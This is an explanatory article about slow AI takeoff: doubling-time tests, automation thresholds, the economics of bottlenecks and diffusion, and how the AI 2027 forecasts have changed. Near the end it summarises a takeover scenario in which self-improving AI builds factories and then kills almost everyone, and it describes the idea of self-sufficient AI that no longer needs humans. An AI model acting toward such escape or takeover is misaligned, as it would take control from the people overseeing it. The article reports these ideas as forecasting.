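# Slow AI takeoff: from automated science to a transformed economy, and the physical signs that would come first

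## What do "slow takeoff" and "fully automated science" mean?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest economic effects to transforming the whole economy. Forecasts of how long it would last range from months to decades. Forecasters disagree partly over factual questions, such as how quickly anyone could build the factories, robots and power stations that a transformed economy would need, and partly because they use terms differently. In its technical sense, "slow takeoff" describes a pace that most people would call very fast, and "automated science" can mean anything from software that improves other software to laboratories that run without staff.

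Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, separate three targets that forecasters often mix up: what AI is technically capable of, what people have deployed, and how far society has changed. They cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is not a measured delay, because the wording of a question alone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. But two people who agree about the technology can still seem decades apart if they are forecasting different targets.

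### The four-year test

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend), proposed a test based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the test in his *Takeoff speeds report*, along with a companion condition that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

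A quantity growing at a continuous rate *g* doubles in 0.693/*g* years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19%, every year. To double in one year, it would have to grow by 100%.

So "slow" means growth at about six times the present rate. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long successive doublings of world output have taken, using estimates the economist Brad DeLong assembled. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took about a thousand years, the one that ended in 1900 took 40, and the fastest, which ended in 1975, took 15. A four-year doubling would be nearly four times as fast as that.

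The invented growth path below shows how the test works.

| Year | Growth in the year | Output (start = 1) | Output relative to four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.03 | – |
| 2 | 5% | 1.08 | – |
| 3 | 8% | 1.17 | – |
| 4 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 18% | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 25% | 1.93 | 1.78 |
| 7 | 35% | 2.60 | 2.23 |
| 8 | 50% | 3.91 | 2.99 |
| 9 | 70% | 6.64 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 100% | 13.29 | 6.89 |

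The first four-year doubling ends in year 7, when the last column first passes 2, and the first one-year doubling comes in year 10. The path therefore counts as slow, even though the two events are only three years apart and the economy ends the decade at thirteen times its original size. A path with annual growth of 3, 3, 3, 10, 30 and 100% would be a fast takeoff, because output doubles in the sixth year after growing by only about half over the previous four.

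Christiano's test depends only on which doubling comes first, so it doesn't measure how sharply growth accelerates from one doubling to the next. Davidson also looks at the ratio between successive doubling times, and calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. If 3% growth preceded the path in the table, its successive doublings would take about 23, 6.1, 1.9 and 1.2 years, with ratios of 3.8, 3.2 and 1.6. The first two ratios fall between his categories, so a path that comfortably passes Christiano's test can still be close to fast by Davidson's measure. In the historical data that Davidson uses, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and every later one had a ratio below 2. His best guess for AI was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 followed by a series slightly below 2, though he gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8.

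History offers few clear exceptions to the general rule that world output doubles over some number of years only after doubling over a period four times as long. Daniel Kokotajlo looked for exceptions for the research group AI Impacts. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. Kokotajlo did not count this as an exception because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen.

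### Capability and economic effect

World output measures what AI has done to the economy. Davidson mostly tracks what AI could do. His main measure is a length of time, which starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could do the same for all of them. The terms in that definition need some unpacking:

- A *cognitive task* is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, and so does the plumber's choice of each next movement, but the physical effort does not. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.
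- *Readily* means that the engineering and the changes to workflow would be profitable, and that organisations could finish them within a year if they made them a priority.
- *Automate* means that there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. One capable system is not enough.

AI can pass these marks without anyone handing work over to it, so Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff, in which the economy itself changes. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave even odds that AI would go from the 20% mark to the 100% mark in under three years. He guessed that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks if the AI was aligned. He described his probabilities as still in flux and not robust. They depend heavily on how much computation it takes to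 train AI that can do everything. When he assumed a lower requirement, his probability of a capabilities takeoff in under three years rose from about 50% to about 70%.

The length of takeoff depends mainly on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first 20%. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, yet Davidson thinks chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do even 20% of human work. If AI is similar, a modest increase in scale might take it most of the way from 20% to 100%. But he also points out that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI's strengths could be similarly uneven, in which case going from 20% to 100% would take a long time. Davidson himself says the weak point of the chimpanzee argument is that it treats intelligence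 as a single scale.

The economy can change more slowly or more quickly than AI improves. Regulation or caution could keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades. Companies could also use their best systems only to speed up their own research, then release them all at once.

### Three meanings of automated science

*Automated AI research*, the narrowest meaning, is when AI systems do the research and engineering that improve AI. Nearly all of this work happens on computers, where an experiment usually means training or testing a model. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), offers a definition in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She would count AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%, a threshold she calls arbitrary.

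A broader meaning covers *all research that a computer can carry out*, in any field, such as mathematics, theoretical physics, simulation and statistical analysis of existing data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how AI has already helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. An AI system could excel at all such work and still need people to grow cells or assemble a telescope.

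*Fully automated science* means that machines do every step of research in every field, including physical experiments. For a new battery material, software might propose the compound in an afternoon, but machines would then have to make it, build it into a cell, and charge and discharge the cell until it wears out. The speed of thought matters less here than robots, instruments and waiting time. A forecast that "AI will do all the research" within a few years is a very different claim under each of these three meanings, mainly because they differ in how much physical work machines must do.

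### Adequacy, parity, supremacy and self-sufficiency

Research is rarely automated all at once. Cotra proposes three thresholds for automation that apply to any sector. Each depends on what would happen to output if the people vanished. Of the three, only parity also depends on what would happen to output if the machines vanished.

In her farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors, weeders and harvesters. They would fall by 100% without people, because the machines would stand idle. Machines already contribute enormously to agriculture but still cannot farm without people. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines complement each other, so each produces little or nothing alone.

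Let *H* be the share of output that a sector would lose without its people, and *M* the share that it would lose without its machines:

- **Adequacy** comes when *H* first drops below 100%. Machines alone can just keep the sector going, however badly.
- **Parity** comes when *M* first exceeds *H*. Losing the machines would then hurt more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy** comes when *H* turns negative, so that removing the people would raise output. Chess has reached this point: a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program except cost.

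Since *M* cannot exceed 100%, a sector cannot reach parity before adequacy. Cotra's definition of fully automated AI research requires *H* to be below 25%, which is somewhat beyond parity. Adequacy is hard to observe when it happens, because no company would hand its research to machines that could barely do it.

Cotra applies the thresholds in particular to AI research and AI production. AI production includes the chips, chip plants, plant equipment, power stations and everything else that goes into making and running AI. She expects production to follow research because automated research would produce AI that can learn new skills, including how to control robots, from far less data than current systems need. The main remaining work would then be to manufacture enough robots and put AI in enough places.

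Self-sufficient AI is a related milestone. In an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines it as a set of AI systems, with the physical infrastructure behind them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house the chips. To expand, the systems would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. As old sources of material ran out, they would need new science to find others.

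The definition depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run power stations but people still did the work, the AI would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra regards this as an advantage, since she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as soon as they can. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she considers self-sufficient AI nearly imminent, while he believes it might never come. Their argument is partly about the limits of present robots and about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers have but nobody has written down.

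### Automated AI research in late 2026

AI now does a growing share of AI research, mostly under human direction. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, "Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work"). The share had been under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Agents have done worse at open-ended work. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and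 colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are few, but they test research judgement, which the companies' figures mostly do not measure.

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams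 Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. The company had said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

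Even a doubling would leave AI research well short of parity. On METR's central figures, AI contributes roughly 0.8 of a present pace of 2, so Anthropic would lose about 40% of its speed without its models. The loss may be larger, since AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period. But in her post on the three thresholds, Cotra guessed that if the people disappeared instead of the models, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She said this was not obvious, and that she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy.

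## Why might automated research take years to change the economy?

Even if AI took over nearly all AI research, and soon afterwards most of the research in other fields that needs only a computer, the rest of the economy could lag behind for two reasons. First, output depends on many tasks at once, so making some of them nearly free may raise the total by much less than one would expect, because the remaining tasks become bottlenecks. Second, the gain is delayed while firms buy new equipment, learn to use it and reorganise their work around it, a process that economists call diffusion.

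### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Economists often call bottleneck tasks "weak links". Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a single seal failed (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Better engines or computers would not have saved the shuttle.

Most production can withstand the failure of one part better than a space shuttle can. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Coffee beans from two suppliers have a high elasticity because a café can switch between them. Flour and ovens have a low one because extra flour is useless to a baker who has run out of oven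 space.

Now suppose that a share *s* of tasks becomes *a* times faster while the rest stay as they were. If output was 1 before the change, it becomes

Y = [s·a^ρ + (1 − s)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. The term a^ρ then shrinks towards zero as *a* grows, and output approaches a ceiling of (1 − s)^(1/ρ). With 90% of tasks sped up (s = 0.9), the formula gives these results:

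| Elasticity σ | ρ | Output after a tenfold speed-up | After a hundredfold speed-up | After an unlimited speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 (in the limit) | 7.9 | 63 | no ceiling |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 9.1 | 90 | no ceiling |

The row for σ = 0.5 is ordinary arithmetic about time. Suppose a project takes nine days at a computer and one day in a laboratory. If AI does the computer work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 days, which is 5.3 times as fast as before. Even if the computer work took no time, the laboratory day would remain, so the project can be at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the same reasoning to science.

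The value of σ therefore matters a great deal. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) use 0.3, citing a meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 0.3 and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates measure substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on substitution between tasks, because a firm facing higher wages can also automate more tasks.

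Computers offer a more direct test. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, its owners should have earned a growing share of income as it became cheaper. Their share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Charles Jones also points out, in the essay that Conversable Economist summarises, that an ordinary desktop machine has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. The US economy nevertheless kept growing at about 2% a year.

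This is good evidence that computing has so far depended heavily on other inputs, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because people still had to decide what spreadsheets should calculate. AI could raise *s*, the share of tasks that machines speed up, as well as *a*. With σ at 0.5, raising *s* from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling from 10 to 100.

### From a single gain to continuing growth

The formula describes a one-off change, but Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model in which machines keep taking over more tasks. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain how it works in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. As machines take over a larger fraction of tasks, the same workforce concentrates on the rest, so each remaining task gets more labour. With ρ = −1 and plenty of capital, every halving of the share of tasks people do makes the workforce four times as productive.

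Output therefore grows steadily if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With ρ = −1, automating 1% of them a year would produce growth of about 2%, close to what rich countries have had for more than a century. AI accelerates growth only if it takes over the remaining tasks faster than earlier machines did. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), Aghion and his co-authors found that output could in principle head towards infinity within a finite time, but that sectors that are hard to improve would keep growth bounded.

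Benjamin Jones asks what the same forces do inside a laboratory with a fixed budget, which it can divide between people and machines as it likes. The rate of progress depends on what share of research tasks AI performs, how good AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He cites estimates from hundreds of fields in which the median field has a ρ of about −1. Those estimates come from comparing the people on research teams, so applying them to machines is an extrapolation. On that assumption, and with a third of the budget going on equipment and other non-labour costs, he derives upper limits on how much AI could speed up research even if it were infinitely good at its tasks:

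| Tasks that AI performs infinitely well | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines already do | 1.44 times |
| All of the tasks that machines already do | 2.25 times |
| All of those, plus 25% of the tasks that people do | 4 times |
| All of those, plus 90% of the tasks that people do | 225 times |

On these figures, how many tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. However intelligent it was, AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration became possible. Jones expects the outcome to differ greatly between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so very capable AI could multiply progress in them enormously. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work, progress might accelerate only modestly.

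Jones gives two examples of a huge improvement in one task that did little to speed up the larger effort. His computer takes a minute to solve a statistical problem that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, won its makers a Nobel Prize, but it has not by itself made drug design much faster. Jones also warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow steps hold back each field of research, and the slow fields then hold back the economy that uses their results.

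Jones and Tonetti calculate that with σ at 0.5, making software infinitely productive would raise US output by only 2%, because software accounts for only about 2% of output. They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all the work that people do, which accounts for a third of output. Total output would rise by 18% with σ at 0.3 and by 50% with σ at 0.5, and it would more than triple with σ at 0.75.

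In their larger exercise, they simulate an economy in which automation produces more ideas, and ideas produce more automation. In one version, machines keep improving relative to workers as fast as they have in US private business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than without any acceleration. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. Even 10% growth is only about half of the 19% a year needed to double output in four years.

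Jones and Tonetti label these numbers preliminary. No official statistics record what share of tasks machines perform, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool estimate it, a step they call "heroic". The faster simulation also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. But their historical finding supports the emphasis on the range of tasks. They calculate that 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Charles Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

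### Why it matters whether machines automate production or research

Trammell and Korinek's review shows that automating production raises growth under almost any standard assumptions, but automating research alone may not.

Production first. If machines can do every job, including making more machines, output no longer depends on the size of the workforce. In the simplest case,

Y = A·K + B·L,

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *B* is the output of each worker. *A* is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If owners keep reinvesting a fixed share of output, the stock of machines grows exponentially even without any new technology. If *A* itself rises, growth keeps accelerating. How large *A* could be is a question about supply chains, which economists can study with input-output tables. *K* would also need land and minerals, but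 Trammell and Korinek think these would slow growth rather than stop it. If natural resources account for 5% of output, full automation of production would still multiply the long-run growth rate more than tenfold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), another review, also concludes that standard models generally predict explosive growth when AI can replace labour in most or all tasks, though regulation could prevent it.

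Research works differently because each discovery tends to make the next one harder. A common model of technological progress is

growth rate of A = c·R^λ / A^β,

where *A* now stands for the level of technology, *R* for research effort and *c* for a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. When machines do the research, *R* can grow along with the economy, so better technology pays for more research and more research improves technology. This loop accelerates without limit only if λ is larger than β. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues put λ/β at about one third for the US economy as a whole, which is well short of what a runaway loop needs. With that ratio, automating research would raise long-run growth in output per person from a third of the rate of population growth to half of it. If the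 population grew by 1% a year, that would be a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%.

But technology can improve enormously before growth settles at its long-run rate. With λ/β at one third, a permanent thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology about ten times as productive, which most people would call a transformation. Trammell and Korinek expect at least a temporary surge. They estimate that if AI software became as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The surge might also last long enough to produce robots that can take over production. Growth would then no longer depend on the supply of workers, and automated research would lead to rapid growth after all,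 though only once someone had built the robots.

Estimates for particular industries are more favourable to a runaway loop than the average. For semiconductors λ/β may be about 5, and for software it appears to be above 1, although both figures leave out help from other industries. AI researchers could also all be copies of the best one, whereas average ability tends to fall as more people enter research. But some experiments must be done in sequence, and AI may run short of the data that only real economic activity generates. Firms might also have less incentive to innovate, because they profit from an invention only until a rival improves on it. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI at first encourages ambitious research, but past a certain level of automation this threat may lead firms to switch to smaller, safer improvements.

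### Replies to the bottleneck argument

The formula for Y holds the slow tasks fixed, but people whose work AI takes over can move to those tasks. Binder, who has analysed how an automated economy could grow, describes an economy in which only one task in 20 still needs people, and a twentieth of the workforce does it at first. If everyone else joins them, and machines expand the other 19 tasks to match, output can grow twentyfold before the human task becomes a limit. This holds even if the tasks cannot substitute for one another.

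Benjamin Jones's model includes this kind of movement, since the laboratory in it can shift its budget between tasks. With ρ = −1 and 90% of spending on tasks that become infinitely productive, this raises the ceiling on output from 10 times its original level to 100 times. Output rises tenfold because the automated tasks no longer limit it, and another tenfold because the whole budget now goes to the tasks that were getting a tenth of it. By contrast, Jones and Tonetti's figure of 18% for automating half of human work assumes that the rest of the economy stays unchanged. If all the resources that AI freed could move to the remaining tasks and be just as productive there, the gain would be nearly 80%.

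Binder's point applies less to Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which workers do move to the remaining tasks. Growth there accelerates slowly because machines take over those tasks slowly. In practice, moving people also takes time, since an unemployed programmer cannot start rewiring houses next month. Extra workers also can't speed up some steps, such as waiting for cells in a dish to divide.

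Tom Davidson and his co-authors (2026) reach a much more dramatic result. In their model, fully automating software research and only 5% of the tasks elsewhere leads to unbounded growth within six years. Three assumptions do most of the work:

- Progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, so better software speeds up work on chips, and better chips speed up work on software.
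- Returns to research diminish slowly in software and hardware, in line with the estimates above.
- The slow tasks do not impose a firm ceiling. Trammell and Korinek describe an earlier version of the model as a generalisation of a condition that they derive for σ = 1, where the table above shows no limit to output.

In Trammell and Korinek's version of the condition, growth explodes if ξ/(1 − α) exceeds β. Here α measures how strongly output depends on capital, ξ measures how strongly research depends on capital, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Automating even a few tasks across the economy raises α and ξ a little, which can be enough when β is small. But if σ is well below 1 and automation stays fixed at 5% of tasks, the other 95% would cap output. Bazzichi and colleagues report that Davidson's group still finds that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation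 spreads fast enough. The six-year figure therefore shows how powerful the feedback could be if people and slow equipment did not hold it back, but it is not good evidence that they won't.

Critics of Jones and Tonetti also object to how their model treats ideas. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that in the model a single stock of ideas improves all tasks, so nobody can aim research at the bottlenecks. Real firms would have a strong reason to do so, since the slowest tasks would also be the most valuable to improve. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. Coey suggests adding digital workers that owners could multiply by investing in them, and allowing machines to make people better at bottleneck tasks instead of only replacing them. He accepts that proposing these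 changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

Some of the disagreement is about dates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by someone who had heard Charles Jones speak, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented. The blogger thinks automation will arrive earlier than Jones allows. Two people can agree on the bottleneck formula and still differ this much because the formula doesn't specify how quickly *s* will rise. Integrated forecasting models such as GATE also have to make assumptions about that.

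Software development already provides an example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026). The formula predicts this kind of gap. With ρ = −1, making 36% of the work 2.8 times as fast would raise output by 30%. Developers still have to decide what to build, test it, review it and persuade someone to use it.

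The comparison is rough, because more coding activity can also mean more code of little value, and some projects may not have reached release yet. But it shows that a bottleneck can occur even in purely digital work, which doesn't have to wait for factories. It also suggests that developers don't immediately move the time they save to the slower steps. If they had quickly shifted it to testing and review, releases should have risen by more.

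### How long steam, electricity and tractors took

Even after a machine can do a job, firms may take decades to use it well. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam added very little to British productivity growth before 1830 and contributed most about a century after Watt's invention. Early engines burned so much coal that a mill beside a river often did better with a water wheel. Steam became much cheaper to use when high-pressure engines spread after 1850. Much of its effect came through railways and ships, which engineers had to design and investors had to pay for.

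Electricity spread faster, but still took about 40 years. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s. By 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they didn't reach half until roughly two decades later, as Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David thought this history could help explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s.

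A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep every machine close to a shaft. Many of the first buyers of electric motors replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. Giving each machine its own motor brought larger gains. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and switch off idle ones.

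Such a factory needed a new building, a reliable electricity supply, and engineers and managers who knew how to lay it out. Owners of old factories also had reason to wait, because a steam plant they had already paid for cost them only fuel and upkeep. Replacing it saved money only if the full cost of a new plant, including construction, was lower than those running costs. Many firms changed over only when their old equipment wore out. Manufacturing productivity finally surged in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

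Tractors show how a single missing ability can slow the adoption of a new machine. US farms had about a thousand tractors in 1910 and about a quarter of a million in 1920, according to official statistics, but fewer than one farm in four had a tractor in 1940. Early models could pull a plough but could not weed between rows of growing maize or cotton without crushing the plants. A farmer who bought one still had to feed horses all year for the weeding, so the tractor replaced fewer animals than it had the power to replace. Manufacturers solved the problem with lighter, higher tractors in the 1920s and added rubber tyres in the 1930s. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

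In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri modelled farmers who always chose the cheaper option and were not held back by habit, lack of credit or ignorance, which historians have often blamed for such delays. They found that tractors would still have spread slowly. The machines kept improving, so farmers often did better by waiting, and low farm wages during the Depression made it cheaper to keep working with horses. If they are right, tractors spread slowly mainly because good ones took a long time to develop. A technology that was clearly better and cheaper from the start could spread much faster.

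### Would AI spread faster?

In some respects AI should spread faster than any of these machines. It reaches customers through computers, phones and networks they already have, and a developer can give millions of users a better model overnight. Unlike an electric motor, it can also do part of the reorganising itself, by rewriting a firm's software, documenting its procedures or training its staff. Sufficiently capable AI might need little reorganisation, because it could take over a remote employee's accounts and duties as a new recruit would. New companies can also organise around AI from the start, with no old plant to pay off.

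These advantages apply mostly to work on computers. A firm that wants AI to run a warehouse, a mine or a chemical plant needs sensors, robots and often a different building. If firms replace 5% of their equipment each year as it wears out, replacing all of it takes 20 years. Very cheap robot labour might cut costs enough for firms to scrap old equipment sooner, but the pace would then be limited by how quickly robot makers could expand their own factories to meet demand.

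Rules and responsibilities can slow the adoption of AI even where no equipment has to change. Hospitals, banks and courts have to know who answers for a mistake, and governments can withhold permission from a system that already works, as operators of self-driving cars have found. AI would also have to learn workers' tacit knowledge on the job. Competition speeds adoption, since a firm that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. But competition is weak in much of health care, education and government, which employ a large share of the workforce.

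The historical delays are therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread through office work, but a better guide where adopting it means rebuilding something physical. Davidson allows about ten years for AI to be deployed, but electric motors took about 20 years to go from under 5% of factory power to half. To meet his schedule, AI would have to spread much faster than electricity did, and through a far wider range of work.

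## What paths from automated research to a changed economy have been described?

Scenarios for the years after automated research range from a world that machines have transformed by 2030 to one that changes no faster than it did in the last century. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Ajeya Cotra and host Rob Wiblin discussed thoughtful people who expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, and others who expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. At 1,000%, output would double about every three and a half months.

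Cotra traces the disagreement to two readings of history. People who expect slow change look at the past 150 years, when rich economies grew by about 2% a year with no visible acceleration from electricity, television or computers. People who expect rapid change look at the past 10,000 years, in which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC to 2% now. The first group points out that enthusiasts have predicted a boom from almost every new technology. The second replies that the bottlenecks sceptics name might keep growth below 1,000%, but are no reason for it to stop at 2%, or even at 10%.

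### AI 2027: superintelligence first, factories afterwards

The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads. It came out in April 2025 and describes this sequence:

- In 2027, AI takes over coding at the leading company and then improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, meaning that it is far better than the best people at every cognitive task.
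- From 2028, superintelligent AI directs the construction of robots and factories. The US and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where builders can avoid the usual red tape.
- By 2030, AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

The last step, self-sufficient AI, comes about three years after AI takes over coding. The scenario has two endings. In one, factories and solar panels spread across prairies and ice caps for about three months in 2030 before the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, people keep control of the AI and begin to colonise space around 2030.

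Scott Alexander, one of the authors of the AI 2027 scenario, explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) why superintelligence comes before new factories in that scenario. Early progress happens inside data centres, so the time needed to build a factory or win a permit hardly matters. This leaves a data centre full of superintelligences in a world that has otherwise barely changed. By the time factories matter, superintelligent AI is already planning them.

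This ordering avoids the usual bottlenecks only if AI can reach superintelligence with roughly the chips that companies already have. AI research also needs experiments, which use a lot of computing power. The second half of the scenario is even harder to check, because nobody has seen how quickly a superintelligence could get a factory built.

### How the authors have changed their dates

Even in 2025, the team behind *AI 2027* did not expect events to move quite as fast as in their scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely single year.

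By January 2026 the team had moved its dates much later, to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Romanian news site HotNews.ro in *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. The article also quoted Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, who said that people were starting to notice how much inertia in the real world would delay a complete change in society.

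A month later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, getting from automated coding to superintelligence would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of a year. Before accounting for AI's help with research, they expected even slower progress, because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

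The forecasts then began to move earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The median moved partly because the measured length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as previously assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by a new model that he lowered his estimate of how long a task an automated coder must be able to handle, from three years of human work to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly and added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

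The largest change came in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

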